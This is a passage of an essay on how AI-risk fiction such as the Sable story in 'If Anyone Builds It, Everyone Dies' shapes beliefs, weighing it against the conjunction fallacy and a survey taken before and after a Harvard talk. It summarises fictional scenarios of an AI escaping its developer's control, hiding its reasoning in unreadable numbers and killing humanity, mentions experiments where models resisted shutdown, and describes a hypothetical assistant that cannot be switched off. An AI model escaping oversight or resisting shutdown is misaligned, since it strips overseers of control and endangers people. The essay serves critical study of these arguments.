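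*AI 2027* got more attention than its authors expected. Lifland puts the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible, and Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. If fiction matters most when it reaches people with power, having Vance as a reader may matter more than millions of views. But his remark doesn't show that the story changed any policy, and the only evidence Lifland gives that many readers came to take fast progress more seriously is his own impression.

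Lifland has some regrets about the response. The title led people to focus on the year, although Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that matches top experts was already 2028 at publication and had moved to about 2030 by the interview. Lifland had also hoped that critics would write rival scenarios, and he found the few they produced disappointing.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which campaigns against building superhuman AI. In the first part of the bestseller, they argue that such AI would kill everyone. The second part is a short science fiction story about an AI called Sable, which escapes the control of Galvanic, the company that trained it, and eventually destroys humanity. According to The Spectator's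 *The end is nigh*, Sable does this with an engineered form of cancer.

The story is good at showing how many options an escaped AI would have. Where one plan might fail, Yudkowsky and Soares often mention others that would also have worked. The story explains less about why Sable wants what it wants, because they make most of that argument in the first part of the book.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares openly shaped the plot of the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for readers. On the book's website, *Why did you pick this setup?* says they set the story close to the present mainly because that was easier to write. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would ruin a plot, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic." In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they made Sable's rise slow because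 readers would have found a faster one harder to believe, though they think it could happen faster in reality.

This admission is awkward in a book meant to inform people, because a reader who judges the danger by Sable's slow progress may expect months of warning that Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to get. But they may have had no better choice, since a story in which everyone dies suddenly would show very little of how it happened.

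Critics dislike how much the book depends on stories. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett and two colleagues complain that it offers parables and the tale of Sable where they expected evidence. Alexander is more sympathetic in his Astral Codex Ten review, noting that the story comes with suitable warnings that it is only an example. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say the arguments in the first part "ultimately carry the case".

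The careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story in a 40-minute video on its channel, AI in Context. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the makers simplified the plot and made Sable more like current AI systems. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. If the story still makes its point without such details, they were not evidence for that point.

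The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists research on parts of the plot, such as experiments in which models resisted being shut down. It also links to critics of the book, including Barnett. These links make it easier to check the story against real systems than any other feature of the four works does, but only for viewers who follow them.

### Treating a story as evidence

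Eighteen years before Sable, Yudkowsky had warned against using fiction in arguments about the future. He wrote in the 2007 essay that when he mentioned advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They talked as if the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films had happened on some other planet and might happen here too, even though they didn't believe the films. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the war begins. He caught himself making the same mistake when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as "crippled", before remembering that the man was fictional.

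Yudkowsky thinks fiction does the most damage before anyone weighs the evidence. He measures a claim's specificity in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Something as detailed as *The Matrix* might be a 100-bit claim, one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures. Even 98 bits of evidence would still leave four. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has therefore skipped nearly all the work of finding out which futures deserve attention.

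He also says that a novelist can't write "I don't know" into the plot. The hero has to carry a particular weapon through a particular door, so a story hides its author's uncertainty even when the author admits it elsewhere. This applies to Sable as much as to Skynet. Yudkowsky's best defence is that his own book puts the argument before the story, so readers don't have to start from the fiction, though they may not remember the two in that order.

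### More convincing and less probable

Added detail can make a story more convincing even though it can't make the story more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though relations end in every case where both events happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

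Suppose the anticipatory story about the household assistant takes ten steps, from the family's request for security to the day the mother can't switch the assistant off. Each step is 90% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each believable, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the author adds ten more details that are just as likely, the story becomes more vivid, but its probability falls to about 12%.

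In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their story "isn't a prediction" and acknowledge that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. But they argue that a scenario shows one path among many, and that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the path to it.

This reply depends on how often other routes would lead to the same outcome. In the household example, the story as written fails 65% of the time. If some other route led to the same takeover in 40% of those cases, the total chance of a takeover would be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40, or about 61%. If no other route existed, it would stay at 35%. Readers can't learn from the story which of these is closer to the truth, because the 40% has to come from an argument or from evidence about real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing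 than one, but a hundred stories by people who all expect disaster would mostly reflect that shared expectation.

Breaking a story into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Six stages at 50% each give about 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be higher. A sceptic can make almost any disaster look nearly impossible by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability.

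The Cold War forecasters may have been partly reasonable. Some of those who considered only the break in relations may not have thought of Poland, and hearing about it could have given them a good reason to raise their estimate. An AI scenario can also give readers a good reason to raise theirs, by describing a route to the outcome that they had missed. Readers then have to estimate the chance of the outcome from all the routes to it, without treating the one in the story as more likely because it is well told.

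### A talk at Harvard

No one seems to have tested whether reading about Sable changes people's beliefs, but one survey covered people who heard Soares make the book's argument in person. On 11 March 2026, he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

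About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones, so the median moved up by one range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
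|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the talk gave them arguments they hadn't heard. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people. The audience wasn't typical of the public, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title. Their median was already 50% before the talk, ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023.

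The survey had no control group, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the argument from the effects of hearing a persuasive author in person and answering the same questions twice. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. They asked the follow-up questions immediately after the talk, and much of the change may have faded within a month, as the effects of the climate stories did.

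The event also included almost no fiction, so it leaves open whether the story of Sable adds anything to the argument. The book is well suited to an experiment because its argument and story are already in separate parts. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read only the first part and others to read both, then ask them a month later why an AI might harm people. If those who had read about Sable were more frightened but no better at answering, the story would have failed in the same way as The Terminator.
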